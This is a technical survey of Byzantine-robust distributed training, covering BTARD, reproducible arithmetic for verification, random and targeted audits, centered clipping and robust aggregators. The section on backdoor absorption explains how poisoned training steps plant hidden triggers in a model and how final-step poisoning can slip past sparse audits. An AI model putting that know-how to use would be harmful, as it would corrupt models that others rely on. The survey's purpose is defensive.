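Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol that limits each gradient and does without a trusted server. They called it BTARD, for Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce. All-reduce is a standard way for machines to average their gradients among themselves. In the version used here, each worker cuts its gradient into n parts, and worker j combines everyone's j-th part. A round goes as follows:

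1. Each worker computes a gradient on the batch that its public seed determines, and publishes a hash of each part. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so the worker cannot change its gradient later.
2. The workers exchange parts. Each combines the parts it receives by centered clipping, a rule that limits how far any one gradient can pull the average, and sends the result to the others.
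3. The workers draw a random number together. Each first publishes the hash of a random string and then reveals the string, and the strings combined give the number. Nobody can choose a string after seeing the others.
4. The random number picks m validators and m workers for them to check. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own.
5. A validator that finds a mismatch accuses its target. All the workers then repeat the calculation. If the gradient was false they ban the target, and if it was correct they ban the accuser.

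The last rule, for which Gorbunov and colleagues cite the Code of Hammurabi, stops attackers from making endless false accusations. A Byzantine validator can still cover for a Byzantine target, but attackers cannot arrange this because the draw comes after they have published their hashes. Gupta and Vaidya's server checks gradients before it updates the model, whereas BTARD checks them afterwards and relies on clipping to keep the damage small until a false gradient is caught.

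A worker can also cheat when it combines the parts. To check this without sending every gradient to every worker, the workers use the shared random number to set a random direction. Each worker then publishes a single number that measures how far its clipped difference from the combined result points in that direction. If the parts were combined correctly, these numbers add up to zero. A validator can expose a worker that publishes a false number to hide the cheating. With n workers, all this adds about n² numbers to each worker's traffic. For 100 workers that is 10,000 numbers, negligible beside a gradient with a billion entries.

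Some violations can't be proven to other workers. If worker 3 reports that worker 8 never sent its part, the others can't tell whether worker 8 failed to send it or worker 3 made a false report. BTARD therefore lets any worker remove another without evidence, but the worker that does so is removed too. Honest workers use this only against offenders, so each use removes at least one Byzantine worker and at most one honest worker. The Byzantine share therefore can't rise if it starts below one half. For example, if seven of sixteen workers are Byzantine, removing one Byzantine and one honest worker leaves six Byzantine workers among fourteen.

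Recomputing a gradient cannot show that an honest worker cheated, but BTARD can still lose one honest worker for every attacker that sacrifices itself in this way. If all seven attackers do this, only two of the nine honest workers are left. Although honest workers remain the majority, the training run may lose much of its computing power.

The checks take fairly little computing power. Gorbunov and colleagues trained successfully with seven attackers among sixteen workers, using one or two validators per round, which takes at most an eighth of the computing power. An accusation requires much more computation because everyone has to repeat the calculation, but each accusation ends in a ban, so attackers can make only a limited number before they are all banned.

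### Why bans make the damage finite

In BTARD, with m validators and n workers, a Byzantine worker has about an m/n chance of being checked each round, so it can send about n/m false gradients on average before it is banned. With sixteen workers and one validator, the average is sixteen. If seven of the workers are Byzantine, the validator will sometimes be Byzantine too, and the average rises to about 27. Each false gradient can shift the model by only a limited amount, so the total damage has a limit that does not depend on how long training lasts. A method that never bans anyone has no such limit, because attackers can keep sending false gradients every round.

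The difference shows in the number of rounds needed to bring the gradient down to length ε on a non-convex problem. For centered clipping without bans, Karimireddy and colleagues proved a bound of order

1/ε² + σ²/(nε⁴) + ασ²/ε⁴

For BTARD, Gorbunov and colleagues proved

1/ε² + σ²/(nε⁴) + n²ασ²/(mε²)

Both formulas leave out constants and the quality of the starting point. The second term comes from noise with n honest workers, and the third comes from the attack. Without bans, the attack term is at least as large as the noise term if there is even one Byzantine worker. With bans, the attack term grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴, so the noise term dominates for small enough ε. The leading term then improves from ασ²/ε⁴ to σ²/(nε⁴), the same as in training with no attackers.

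The table shows the terms for 100 workers, five of them Byzantine, with ten validators and σ = 1.

| Target ε | Noise term | Attack term without bans | Attack term with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 5 million | 500,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 billion | 50 billion | 50 million |

At ε = 0.1, the bound with bans is worse than the bound without them. The attackers do most of their damage before anyone catches them, and a short run has little time to recover. Because the bounds leave out constants, the exact point where they cross means little, but the advantage of bans depends on training for long enough.

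Alistarh and colleagues proved a lower bound for convex problems under which Byzantine workers always add about α²/ε² rounds. BTARD's bound for convex problems is lower than that when ε is small and α is larger than 1/√n. The two results don't conflict, because the lower bound's attackers send gradients that would be honest for a different loss, and they can go undetected only if nobody can repeat their calculations.

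The theorem requires a smooth loss and a fixed set of Byzantine workers. At most a tenth of the workers computing gradients in a round can be Byzantine, which excludes the experimental setting with seven Byzantine workers out of sixteen. The noise must be spread fairly evenly over the gradient's entries and must not have very heavy tails. Gorbunov and colleagues also analysed a version for heavier tails, including infinite variance, but only for convex problems.

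Clipping matters less in the proof than in the protocol. To set it correctly, the workers would have to know how many attackers are active in each round, which would make the attack term n times smaller. In the more realistic case, shown in the table, they don't know this number, so the proof uses plain averaging without clipping and the guarantee comes from checks and bans. A further test limits the damage by making everyone repeat the combining step when more than half of the workers report that a combined part is too far from their own.

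Shared data is the condition that matters most for federated learning. Let ζ² be the mean squared distance between an honest worker's true gradient and the honest average. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a proof that when workers have private data, no method can guarantee a squared gradient length below the order of αζ². An attacker can shift its gradient by about ζ and look like an honest worker with unusual data, and nobody else has the data needed to disprove this.

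### Getting honest machines to agree

Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums into pieces that they add in parallel, and different chips split them differently. Two honest workers can therefore compute gradients that differ in the last digits. Any difference changes the hash, so a check that requires identical hashes would ban one of the workers.

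One solution is to accept small differences. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking outsourced training, sets a tolerance so that honest runs on different hardware can pass. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) object in *ReplayAudit* that an attacker can stay within the tolerance and let small shifts accumulate. Record-based thresholds have the same weakness on a larger scale, because differences between batches are normally much larger than rounding errors.

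The stricter solution is to make every machine round in the same way. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verde* with RepOps, a library of operations that always add numbers in a fixed order. They work at Gensyn, which runs a marketplace for computing power where the machines belong to strangers and vary widely.

RepOps makes the dispute protocol Verde possible. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their results match, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee looks for the first point where the providers disagreed. At least one provider must be honest, but a majority need not be. If all the providers collude on the same false result, the client accepts it.

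The referee can settle a dispute without training the model. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and both providers save their state every 400. The referee compares hashes of these states to find the first block of 400 steps in which the providers diverge. The providers rerun that block, saving every 20 steps, and then rerun the 20 steps where they first diverge, saving every step. This identifies the disputed step after each provider has repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the job. The providers then send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee repeats at most one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

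The providers do most of the extra work. At least two of them have to run the whole job, and fixed-order arithmetic slows them all down. Arun and colleagues found that RepOps added 67% to the training time of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a 40 GB A100 GPU, and 374% on the smaller T4. They put the total computation at less than ten times that of an unchecked run. A cryptographic proof of correct training would not need a second provider, but it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

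*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes another way to make results match. The trainer computes at higher precision, rounds the results, and records the rounding decisions that could have gone either way so that an auditor can copy them. According to Arun and colleagues, this method takes only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, but it produces 18 MB of records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They add that the method fails if an error is too large for the extra precision to absorb.

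The first version of RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and on one GPU at a time, so it could not check a run shared among many workers. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the single-GPU limit by fixing the order in which machines combine their gradients and making the sequence of batches independent of the number of machines. They also trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step of that run on a single Nvidia GPU, Apple computer or CPU and compare the result bit for bit.

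Exact agreement takes less computation if all the machines have the same type of GPU and the same software. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. The settings that made this possible added 13% to 50% to the step time of a 7-billion-parameter model, depending on sequence length. Every worker uses these settings in every round, even when it isn't checked, so they can add more computing time than the checks do.

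### How much checking is enough

Random checks are good at catching workers that cheat often, but they usually miss one that cheats once. Xia and colleagues calculated that an auditor that replays 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of catching a single false step. The chance of catching at least one rises to 23% with five false steps and 41% with ten.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve on purely random checks by aiming most of the checks at suspicious steps, as Gupta and Vaidya had suggested. Their auditor ranks the steps by how unusual the reported change in loss and the size of the update are, and draws most of its sample from the top 15%. They compared how long aimed and random checks took when each had at least a 90% chance of picking a false step. When the provider cheated by quadrupling the learning rate, aimed checks took 49% less time with five false steps and 67% less with ten. When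 the provider skipped five updates, which did not look unusual, aimed checks took 38% longer. They chose the sample sizes knowing which steps were false, so a real auditor could not count on these savings.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, asked how little auditing a model's owner can safely do. In their setting, the owner gives each training step to one randomly chosen worker and uses the result directly. The attackers want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Planting it takes some number of consecutive poisoned steps, and enough consecutive honest steps erase it.

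The owner audits a random fraction of the steps and rejects any update that fails. A worker that fails an audit is not banned, but its weight in the random draw falls by 20%. Seddik and colleagues argue that any positive rate of auditing will eventually drive the attackers' share of the steps to zero if they keep attacking. This long-run result doesn't establish how many audits are enough for a run of a given length.

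One experiment trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with 100 workers, half of them Byzantine. Without audits, a backdoor attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. Auditing 10% of the steps, with a simulated check that caught 90% of poisoned updates, cut this to 7.2% and added 2.8% to the running time.

This is hard to reconcile with the penalty described in the paper. The attackers receive at most half of the 10,000 steps, so the audits should catch them at most 450 times, or nine times each. Nine cuts of 20% leave a worker with 13% of its original weight, so the attackers would still receive about 12% of the steps at the end of the run. Seddik and colleagues estimated that erasing this backdoor takes 28 honest steps in a row. At that rate of attack, any given stretch of 28 steps would have only about a 4% chance of being free of poison. The result would make more sense if each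 failed audit reduced the weight of all the attackers, but the paper's formula penalizes only the worker that failed.

A permanent ban would remove the attackers much faster. If the owner banned each worker after its first failed audit, and the attackers poisoned every step they received, all fifty attackers would be gone after about 3,000 steps on average. The argument for a milder penalty is that the audit might sometimes fail an honest worker, which is a real concern when honest machines' results do not match exactly.

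Auditing at a moderate rate doesn't protect the last few steps. Seddik and colleagues assume that the attackers don't know when training will end, because attackers who knew could wait and poison the model just before its release. They estimate that two poisoned steps in a row are enough to plant this backdoor. If attackers were assigned the final two steps, both steps would escape a 10% audit about 83% of the time, and no honest training would follow to erase the damage.

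## The case for limiting every worker's influence and naming no one

A server can protect training without deciding which workers are malicious. In the method Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, each worker sends an average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one, which reduces the noise that can hide a steady bias. The server then caps how far any worker's average can move the model. Because the same cap applies to everyone, the server accuses nobody, and an honest worker with an unusual batch loses only part of its influence. However, attackers stay until the end of the run and can keep pushing the model within the cap.

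### Why the server needs to know who sent what

The design starts from the lower bound for methods that ignore workers' names. The proof of that bound uses two training problems that look the same to such a method but have different solutions. A version with 200 workers and a single parameter x shows how the proof works.

In the first problem, every worker is honest. The loss is x²/2 − 0.2x, which is lowest at x = 0.2. A worker's stochastic gradient is x for 96% of batches and x − 5 for the other 4%, so on average it equals the true gradient, x − 0.2. In each round, about eight workers send x − 5 by chance.

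In the second problem, the loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. Honest workers always send x. Of the 200 workers, 48 are Byzantine (α = 0.24). In each round, about eight of them send x − 5, and the other Byzantine workers send x.

A server that ignores workers' names receives the same mixture of values in both problems, so it can't tell whether to aim for 0.2 or 0, no matter how many rounds it runs. A server that tracks names can soon tell, because after 100 rounds nearly every worker in the first problem has sent x − 5 at least once, while 152 workers in the second problem never have.

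In general, the error that Karimireddy and colleagues proved unavoidable for such methods is at least of the order of

ασ²/μ

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. A flatter loss makes the error larger. If the curvature in the example falls from 1 to 0.1, the two minima are 2 apart instead of 0.2.

This bound applies to per-round filtering with Krum, the median or the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each entry and averages the rest. It also applies to a server that takes a median in every round and averages the medians over time, because those averages don't track individual workers. The bound doesn't apply to methods that use each worker's history separately, whether or not they remove anyone. It also doesn't apply to Zeno, whose server has its own data.

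The bound describes a worst case, so a method without memory may still do well on a particular problem. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) adapts the averaging of workers' gradients to a newer optimizer called Muon. It cites the bound as a reason to use history but does not claim that all methods without memory fail on every problem.

### Worker momentum

The running average that each worker keeps is called momentum. Worker i starts with mᵢ = 0. In each round it computes a stochastic gradient gᵢ, updates its average and sends the result to the server:

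mᵢ ← (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ

The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients, where β is a number between 0 and 1. That is ten gradients for β = 0.9 and a hundred for β = 0.99.

The attacker in the earlier example shifts every gradient by 0.3 when honest errors have a standard deviation of 1. With β = 0.99, the errors in an honest worker's average have a standard deviation of only about 0.07, because most of the noise cancels. The attacker's shifts don't cancel, so their average is still 0.3, which is now more than four standard deviations. A Byzantine worker can misreport its average and send a smaller shift, but to hide as well as it did before, it has to cut the shift to about 0.02.

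SafeguardSGD uses the same arithmetic, but it removes a worker only once that worker's sum is far enough from the others. Momentum brings the honest messages closer together, so a false message that stays among them can do little harm.

Each worker stores its own average, which spares the server the two sums per worker that SafeguardSGD requires.

The drawback is that the older gradients in the average were computed on earlier versions of the model. The learning rate therefore has to be low enough that the model changes little over the averaging period. In the proof, 1 − β is proportional to the learning rate.

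### Centered clipping

A Byzantine worker can still send an enormous vector and call it an average. To limit the effect, the server starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result, and computes

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

where ‖mᵢ − v‖ is the distance from the reference to worker i's message and τ is the cap. A message within τ of the reference counts in full. If a message is further away, the server shortens the difference to τ and keeps its direction.

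Suppose five workers train a model with one parameter, the reference is 1.0 and the cap is 1.

| Worker | Value sent | Difference from reference | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Honest | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Honest | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Honest, unusual batch | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Byzantine | −100 | −101 | −1.0 |

The clipped differences average 0.04, so the result is 1.04, whereas the plain mean would be −18.76. The server has halved the unusual worker's difference, but that worker still raises the result by 0.2. If the server had excluded that worker and clipped the other four differences, the result would be 0.8, which is further from the honest mean of 1.55.

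The attacker lowers the result by 0.2, and sending minus a billion would not lower it any further. Karimireddy and colleagues found that clipping, even without momentum, easily withstood the huge random vectors that ruined SafeguardSGD's model in a single round.

Clipping honest messages also causes error, so the cap τ has to balance two effects. If a fraction α of the workers are Byzantine, they can shift the result by at most about ατ, which favours a small cap. Let ρ² be the mean squared distance between two honest messages. Clipping honest messages shifts the result by at most about ρ²/τ, which favours a large cap. The two shifts are equal when τ = ρ/√α, which gives a squared error of order αρ². No rule can improve on that order without further assumptions about the honest messages.

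The guarantee has large constants. It requires α to be at most 0.1 and bounds the squared error by 4,000αρ² plus a term that shrinks if the server repeats the clipping. At α = 0.1 the first term is 400ρ², whereas any single honest message has an expected squared error of at most about ρ². When the reference is already within about ρ of the truth, the proof gives roughly 30αρ² after one pass, which is still 3ρ² at α = 0.1. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants.

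The ideal cap also depends on α and ρ, whose values a server doesn't have. In practice, almost all the experiments used one pass and a cap of 100. In a separate test without momentum, accuracy was stable with caps of 0.1, 10 and 1,000.

### What attackers cost while they stay in

With momentum and a suitable robust aggregator, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is at most of the order of

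√((σ²/T) · (1/n + α))

The median and Krum don't qualify as suitable, because they can ignore rare but honest data.

This error goes to zero as training continues, so attackers can delay training but can't stop it. Adding machines does little to reduce the delay. With 100 workers and α = 0.1, the bracket is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so reaching a given accuracy takes 11 times as many rounds as without attackers. Using 1,000 workers instead of 100 cuts the number of rounds by 90% when everyone is honest, but by only 8% when a tenth are Byzantine. Bans based on recomputation allow a better rate in long runs, because they make the attackers' total damage finite.

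The error reaches zero only if the workers use longer averages for longer runs. In the proof, 1 − β shrinks like 1/√T, so a run a hundred times as long needs an averaging period ten times as long. If β stays fixed, the attackers' contribution to the squared error of each update settles at a level proportional to

ασ²(1 − β)

and can remain there for as long as they stay in. With β = 0.99, this is about a hundredth of the level without momentum.

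Karimireddy and colleagues also analysed a faster version, in which each worker computes two gradients on the same batch, one for the current model and one for the previous model. The difference corrects the older gradients in the average. The number of rounds needed to reduce the gradient to length ε falls from the order of 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³. The faster version requires twice as many gradient calculations per round and a stronger assumption about how smoothly gradients change.

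Researchers are still developing the approach. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, combined two layers of momentum with compressed messages. Their method takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds without large batches, and they proved that it converges with a smaller remaining error.

### The dispute over permanent removal

Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanent removal risky, and the server cannot undo it. If clipping shortens an honest worker's message by mistake, however, the worker regains its full influence once its messages are close to the reference again.

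One variant of SafeguardSGD readmits every worker at the end of each window, but Karimireddy and colleagues object that its performance is sensitive to its settings. Shortening the window lets attackers back in more often, each time getting at least one more false gradient into the model, while lengthening it keeps wrongly removed workers out for longer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that their guarantee still applies with these resets, because the proof only needs its conditions to hold within the current window.

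The other main objection is to the limit V on honest errors, which rules out even Gaussian noise. The weaker condition that Allen-Zhu and colleagues offer in reply is that the probability of an error longer than s is at most

2 · exp(−s²/(2V²))

Under this condition, an error longer than 5V occurs at most about once in 134,000 honest gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues assume only that the variance is at most σ², which allows an error of 5σ as often as once in 25.

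The stronger assumption leads to a bound that looks better. To reach a point with a small gradient, SafeguardSGD needs a number of rounds proportional to α² + 1/n, compared with α + 1/n for momentum with a robust aggregator. With 100 workers and α = 0.1, these factors are 0.02 and 0.11. The difference comes from rare, extreme honest gradients, such as x − 5 in the example above, which attackers can imitate. If every honest message were within ρ of a known centre, the server could set the cap at ρ without clipping any of them. The attackers could then shift the result by at most αρ, giving a squared error of α²ρ² instead of αρ².

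But the two bounds use different measures of noise, since V is the largest error an honest worker makes and σ is a typical one. In the problems used to prove the lower bound, V² is about 6σ²/α. That makes α²V² about 6ασ², so SafeguardSGD's apparent advantage disappears.

The objection therefore matters more for some tasks than for others. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the noise in standard image recognition with large batches as nearly Gaussian, which suits SafeguardSGD's weaker condition. They expect heavy-tailed noise, which violates that condition, in language tasks and in datasets with rare classes.

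SafeguardSGD also has a stronger guarantee in one respect, as Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge. It reaches approximate local minima, whereas their theorem guarantees only a small gradient, which a saddle point also has.

### Dropping links at random

A method can also act on suspicion without making a permanent decision. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for networks without a server. Each worker holds its own copy of the model and a tracker, a vector that estimates the average gradient across the network. In each round, the worker averages its model and tracker with those of its neighbours, uses the tracker to update its model, and adds the change in its own gradient to the tracker.

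Each worker clips every incoming message to within a fixed distance, the cap, of its own vector. Because the two workers on a link use the same cap, clipping doesn't change the average of the honest workers. Suppose two honest neighbours hold 0 and 4, and the cap is 1.5. The first treats the other's value as 1.5, and the second treats the other's value as 2.5. They move towards each other by the same amount, so their average stays at 2.

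The network also closes suspicious links at random. Two neighbours compute a score S from the distance between their models and the distance between their trackers, each relative to the size of the vectors. The score lies between 0 and 8. If S is at most a tolerance S₀, the link stays open. Otherwise it opens in that round with probability

exp(−λ(S − S₀))

where λ sets how strictly the rule treats high scores. In their experiments, Dezhboro and colleagues used S₀ = 3 and λ = 1. Even the most suspicious link possible would then open about once in 150 rounds.

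The convergence proofs require the average honest loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. If every link to a Byzantine worker is always closed, the error falls exponentially to a floor that depends only on the noise in honest gradients. Dezhboro and colleagues call this an idealised benchmark, since their own rule never closes a link permanently.

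When some of these links can open, false contributions to the trackers can add up without limit. To prevent this, each worker discards a fixed share of its tracker in every round. If the share is 10%, the accumulated error in the average tracker can't exceed nine times what the attackers can add in one round. Training then converges to within a fixed distance of the solution, but the bound includes a term for the attackers that doesn't vanish however long training lasts. Lowering the learning rate, the usual way to reduce noise, makes part of this term larger, because the honest steps get smaller while the attackers can still push the model as far as before.

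Dezhboro and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with 20 workers, four of them Byzantine. The honest workers held different mixtures of digits. Under the variance attack, links to attackers were open 33% of the time and links between honest workers only 21%, so a server that banned workers based on these scores would have tended to remove honest ones. Clipping and discarding part of the tracker still kept accuracy at 88.3%. Without discarding, accuracy fell to 5.9%, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. The experiments used a higher learning rate and gave Byzantine neighbours more weight than the theorem allows, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

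### Comparing gradients with the server's own

If the server has some trustworthy data, it can use them to judge each message, as Zeno does. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, developed a method of this kind called Grad-BANT. The server computes a reference gradient g₀ and gives worker i's gradient uᵢ the score

g₀ · uᵢ − (Lγ/2) · ‖uᵢ‖²

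where γ is the learning rate and L limits how fast the reference gradient can change. A positive score guarantees that a step along uᵢ would reduce the loss on the server's data. If g₀ = 1 and Lγ = 0.5, a worker that sends 1 scores 0.75. One that sends −1 scores −1.25, and one that sends 10 scores −15, because a step that long could overshoot.

A worker with a negative score has no influence in that round. The server weights the others based on their scores, which it smooths over time, so a worker that scored badly can recover gradually. To save bandwidth, workers compress their gradients with random projections that roughly preserve the inner products used to compute the score.

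The theorem holds with only one honest worker and does not require a convex loss. It bounds the average squared length of the true gradient by three terms. The first shrinks as training continues and is proportional to 1/(1 − α), so it is ten times as large when nine in ten workers are Byzantine as when none are. The second comes from differences between the honest workers' data and shrinks as the learning rate decreases.

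The third term depends on how well the server's data represent everyone else's, and it does not shrink. Shestakov and colleagues assume that the squared distance between the reference gradient and the true gradient is at most η₀ plus the product of η₁ and the true gradient's squared length, with η₁ below 1. Without compression, the third term is 2η₀/(1 − η₁).

The server could get at least as good a guarantee by training alone. If it ignored the workers and trained on its own data until the reference gradient was zero, the same assumption would bound the squared length of the true gradient by η₀/(1 − η₁), which is half the third term. The guarantee therefore protects the server from attackers but doesn't show that the server gains anything from the honest workers.

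## The case for keeping everyone when the attack is weak

Excluding a worker makes each update noisier because the server has fewer gradients to average. If the worker's gradients are only slightly wrong, they may reduce the noise by more than they distort the average. In that case it is better to keep the worker, even one known to be Byzantine. This argument holds for a single round, but over a long run it holds only for very small biases, unless the honest workers' data differ so much that no server could identify the attackers.

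### The break-even point

A simple model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each of n workers sends the true gradient plus an independent random error with variance σ², and a fraction α of them also add the same bias b. (If the gradient has many entries, σ² is their total variance and b is the length of the bias.) If the server averages everyone, the noise contributes σ²/n to the expected squared error. The bias shifts the average by αb, so the total is

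σ²/n + α²b²

If the server removes exactly the attackers, it averages (1 − α)n unbiased gradients, and the expected squared error is

σ²/((1 − α)n)

Removal therefore adds ασ²/((1 − α)n) of noise and saves α²b² of bias. Keeping everyone is better when

b² < σ²/(nα(1 − α))

With ten workers, four of them Byzantine, the break-even bias is b = 0.65σ. At a bias of 0.3σ, the squared error is 0.114σ² with everyone and 0.167σ² without the attackers, so keeping them lowers the error by almost a third. At a bias of σ, keeping them raises the error to 0.26σ².

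In the variance attack, the Byzantine workers all send the same vector instead of separate noisy gradients. The formula still applies if they estimate the mean from their own αn gradients, because αn copies of the average of those gradients have the same sum as the gradients themselves.

A lone attacker is worth keeping if its bias is below about σ, however many workers there are. But if the Byzantine share α stays fixed, the break-even bias falls as the number of workers grows, because averaging over many honest workers already removes most of the noise. At α = 0.4, the break-even bias is 0.65σ for ten workers and 0.065σ for a thousand.

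The comparison is biased toward removal because it assumes that the server makes no mistakes. If the server also removed two of the six honest workers, the squared error would be 0.25σ² and the break-even point would rise to 0.97σ.

Longer training weakens the case for keeping attackers, because random errors average out over the rounds while a steady bias remains. Over T rounds, the noise terms shrink by a factor of T and α²b² stays the same, so the break-even bias falls by a factor of √T. With four attackers among ten workers, it is 0.065σ after 100 rounds and 0.0065σ after 10,000. If the attackers' bias is 0.3σ, the server benefits from keeping them for four rounds, but from the fifth round onwards it would be better off without them.

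The server may still be unable to find the attacker. In the earlier example of a running sum, a worker stays in for T rounds if its average bias is below 4σ/√T, while the break-even bias is 0.65σ/√T. Both thresholds fall at the same rate, so however long the run, a server that relies on records keeps attackers whose bias is between one and roughly six times the break-even level, even though they are harmful enough to justify removal.

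In real training, unlike in this simplified model, the true gradient changes as the parameters change, and the bias may change too. If the bias keeps changing direction, it partly cancels out, as noise does, and the break-even point falls more slowly.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a "mild" Byzantine worker may even speed up training when the loss is not convex, because a slightly wrong gradient can carry the model out of a poor local minimum. But the server can get this effect without an attacker by adding random noise, as SafeguardSGD does.

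### The cost of discarding a fixed number

Many robust aggregators discard the same number of gradients in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. If all the workers are honest and the server averages only m of their n gradients, the variance of the update is about σ²/m instead of σ²/n. When noise limits progress, training takes about n/m times as many rounds.

Krum is the extreme case because it keeps only one gradient (m = 1). MultiKrum discards far fewer. The version that El-Mhamdi and colleagues analysed averages n − αn − 2 gradients, which is five out of 10 when α = 0.3 and 88 out of 100 when α = 0.1.

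Multi-Bulyan applies MultiKrum repeatedly and then, for each entry of the gradient, averages the values closest to the median. When everyone is honest, it runs at about 1 − 2α times the speed of the plain mean, or 80% when α = 0.1, and it needs α to be below a quarter. However, it prevents an attack that distance-based rules allow, in which the attacker concentrates its whole permitted distance on one entry. In a model with d parameters, the change to that entry may exceed the normal variation by a factor of √d.

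Discarding more gradients doesn't necessarily give better protection. Bareilles and colleagues found that their upper bound on MultiKrum's worst-case error is lowest when the rule keeps (1 − α)n gradients, the most their analysis allows. For ten workers, one of them Byzantine, they showed that the worst-case ratio of squared error to the spread of honest gradients is between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum with nine gradients. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these bounds which rule is better in this case.

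A filter that cannot recognise the attackers makes the update noisier without reducing their average share of it. Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that Zeno could not tell honest from Byzantine workers under label flipping, so in effect it averaged six workers chosen at random from ten. The update had the noise of six workers instead of ten, and on average 40% of those six were still Byzantine.

SafeguardSGD averages all n gradients unless a worker's record looks suspicious, so it avoids the waste of discarding a fixed number each round. That waste is an objection to certain per-round filters, but only a weak objection to permanently excluding workers based on their records.

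### Guessing the number of attackers

To use a rule such as the trimmed mean, the server must decide how many extreme values to drop. Let α̂ be the fraction of Byzantine workers that the server prepares for, and α the fraction actually present. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) studied how much accuracy is lost to robustness when α = 0. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) extended the analysis to any α below one half.

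If α̂ is too low, a rule may give no protection. Suppose a trimmed mean drops the three highest and three lowest values of each entry, and four attackers send enormous positive values. One of these remains in the average and can be as large as the attacker likes. Chen and colleagues proved that training can diverge in this situation, whatever the learning rate.

If α̂ is too high, training stays stable but becomes less accurate. The worst-case ratio of squared error to the spread of honest messages is at least

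α̂/(1 − α − α̂)

and the best rules match this up to a constant factor. Without any attackers, a rule that prepares for one Byzantine worker in sixteen has a bound of 0.07, and a rule that prepares for seven has a bound of 0.78.

A rule built to resist a malicious minority must sometimes ignore an honest one. Suppose all sixteen workers are honest, but nine have data for which the best value of a parameter is 0 and seven have data for which it is −1. With losses of equal curvature, the best value for the whole group is −7/16. But the same messages could come from nine honest workers and seven attackers, so a rule that guarantees protection against seven attackers must choose 0. This conflict wouldn't arise if all the workers had the same data. In the theory of Chen and colleagues, which leaves out the noise from random batches, the harm from overestimating the number of attackers is proportional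 to how much the workers' data differ.

They tested this by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and a trimmed mean. In some runs all the workers were honest, and in others four sent random vectors. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Attackers the rule prepares for | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data |
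|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain mean) | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 79.5 | 62.3 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

When the workers' data are similar, protecting against seven attackers lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points if there are none, while having no protection against four real attackers reduces the model to guessing among ten classes. The server should therefore use protection unless there is very strong reason to trust the workers. When the data are very different, full protection lowers accuracy by 22 points if there are no attackers. This makes the case for keeping everyone strongest where workers hold their own data, as in federated learning. However, the random vectors were a strong attack, so these results don't show how well the plain mean works under a weak one.

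### The plain mean under label poisoning

Label poisoning is the most realistic example of a weak attack. Poisoned workers have false labels in their data but otherwise follow the procedure. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of email users who mark spam as legitimate while a shared spam filter learns from their mail.

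Two distances determine how well the plain mean performs. The first, ξ, is the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient, computed over all its data, and the average of the honest workers' gradients. It is large when these workers hold very different data. The second, A, is the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the same average. A would have no limit if workers could send anything. If they can only falsify labels, A is bounded in softmax regression, a simple classifier with a single layer of weights, because the size of an image limits the size of its gradient whatever its label.

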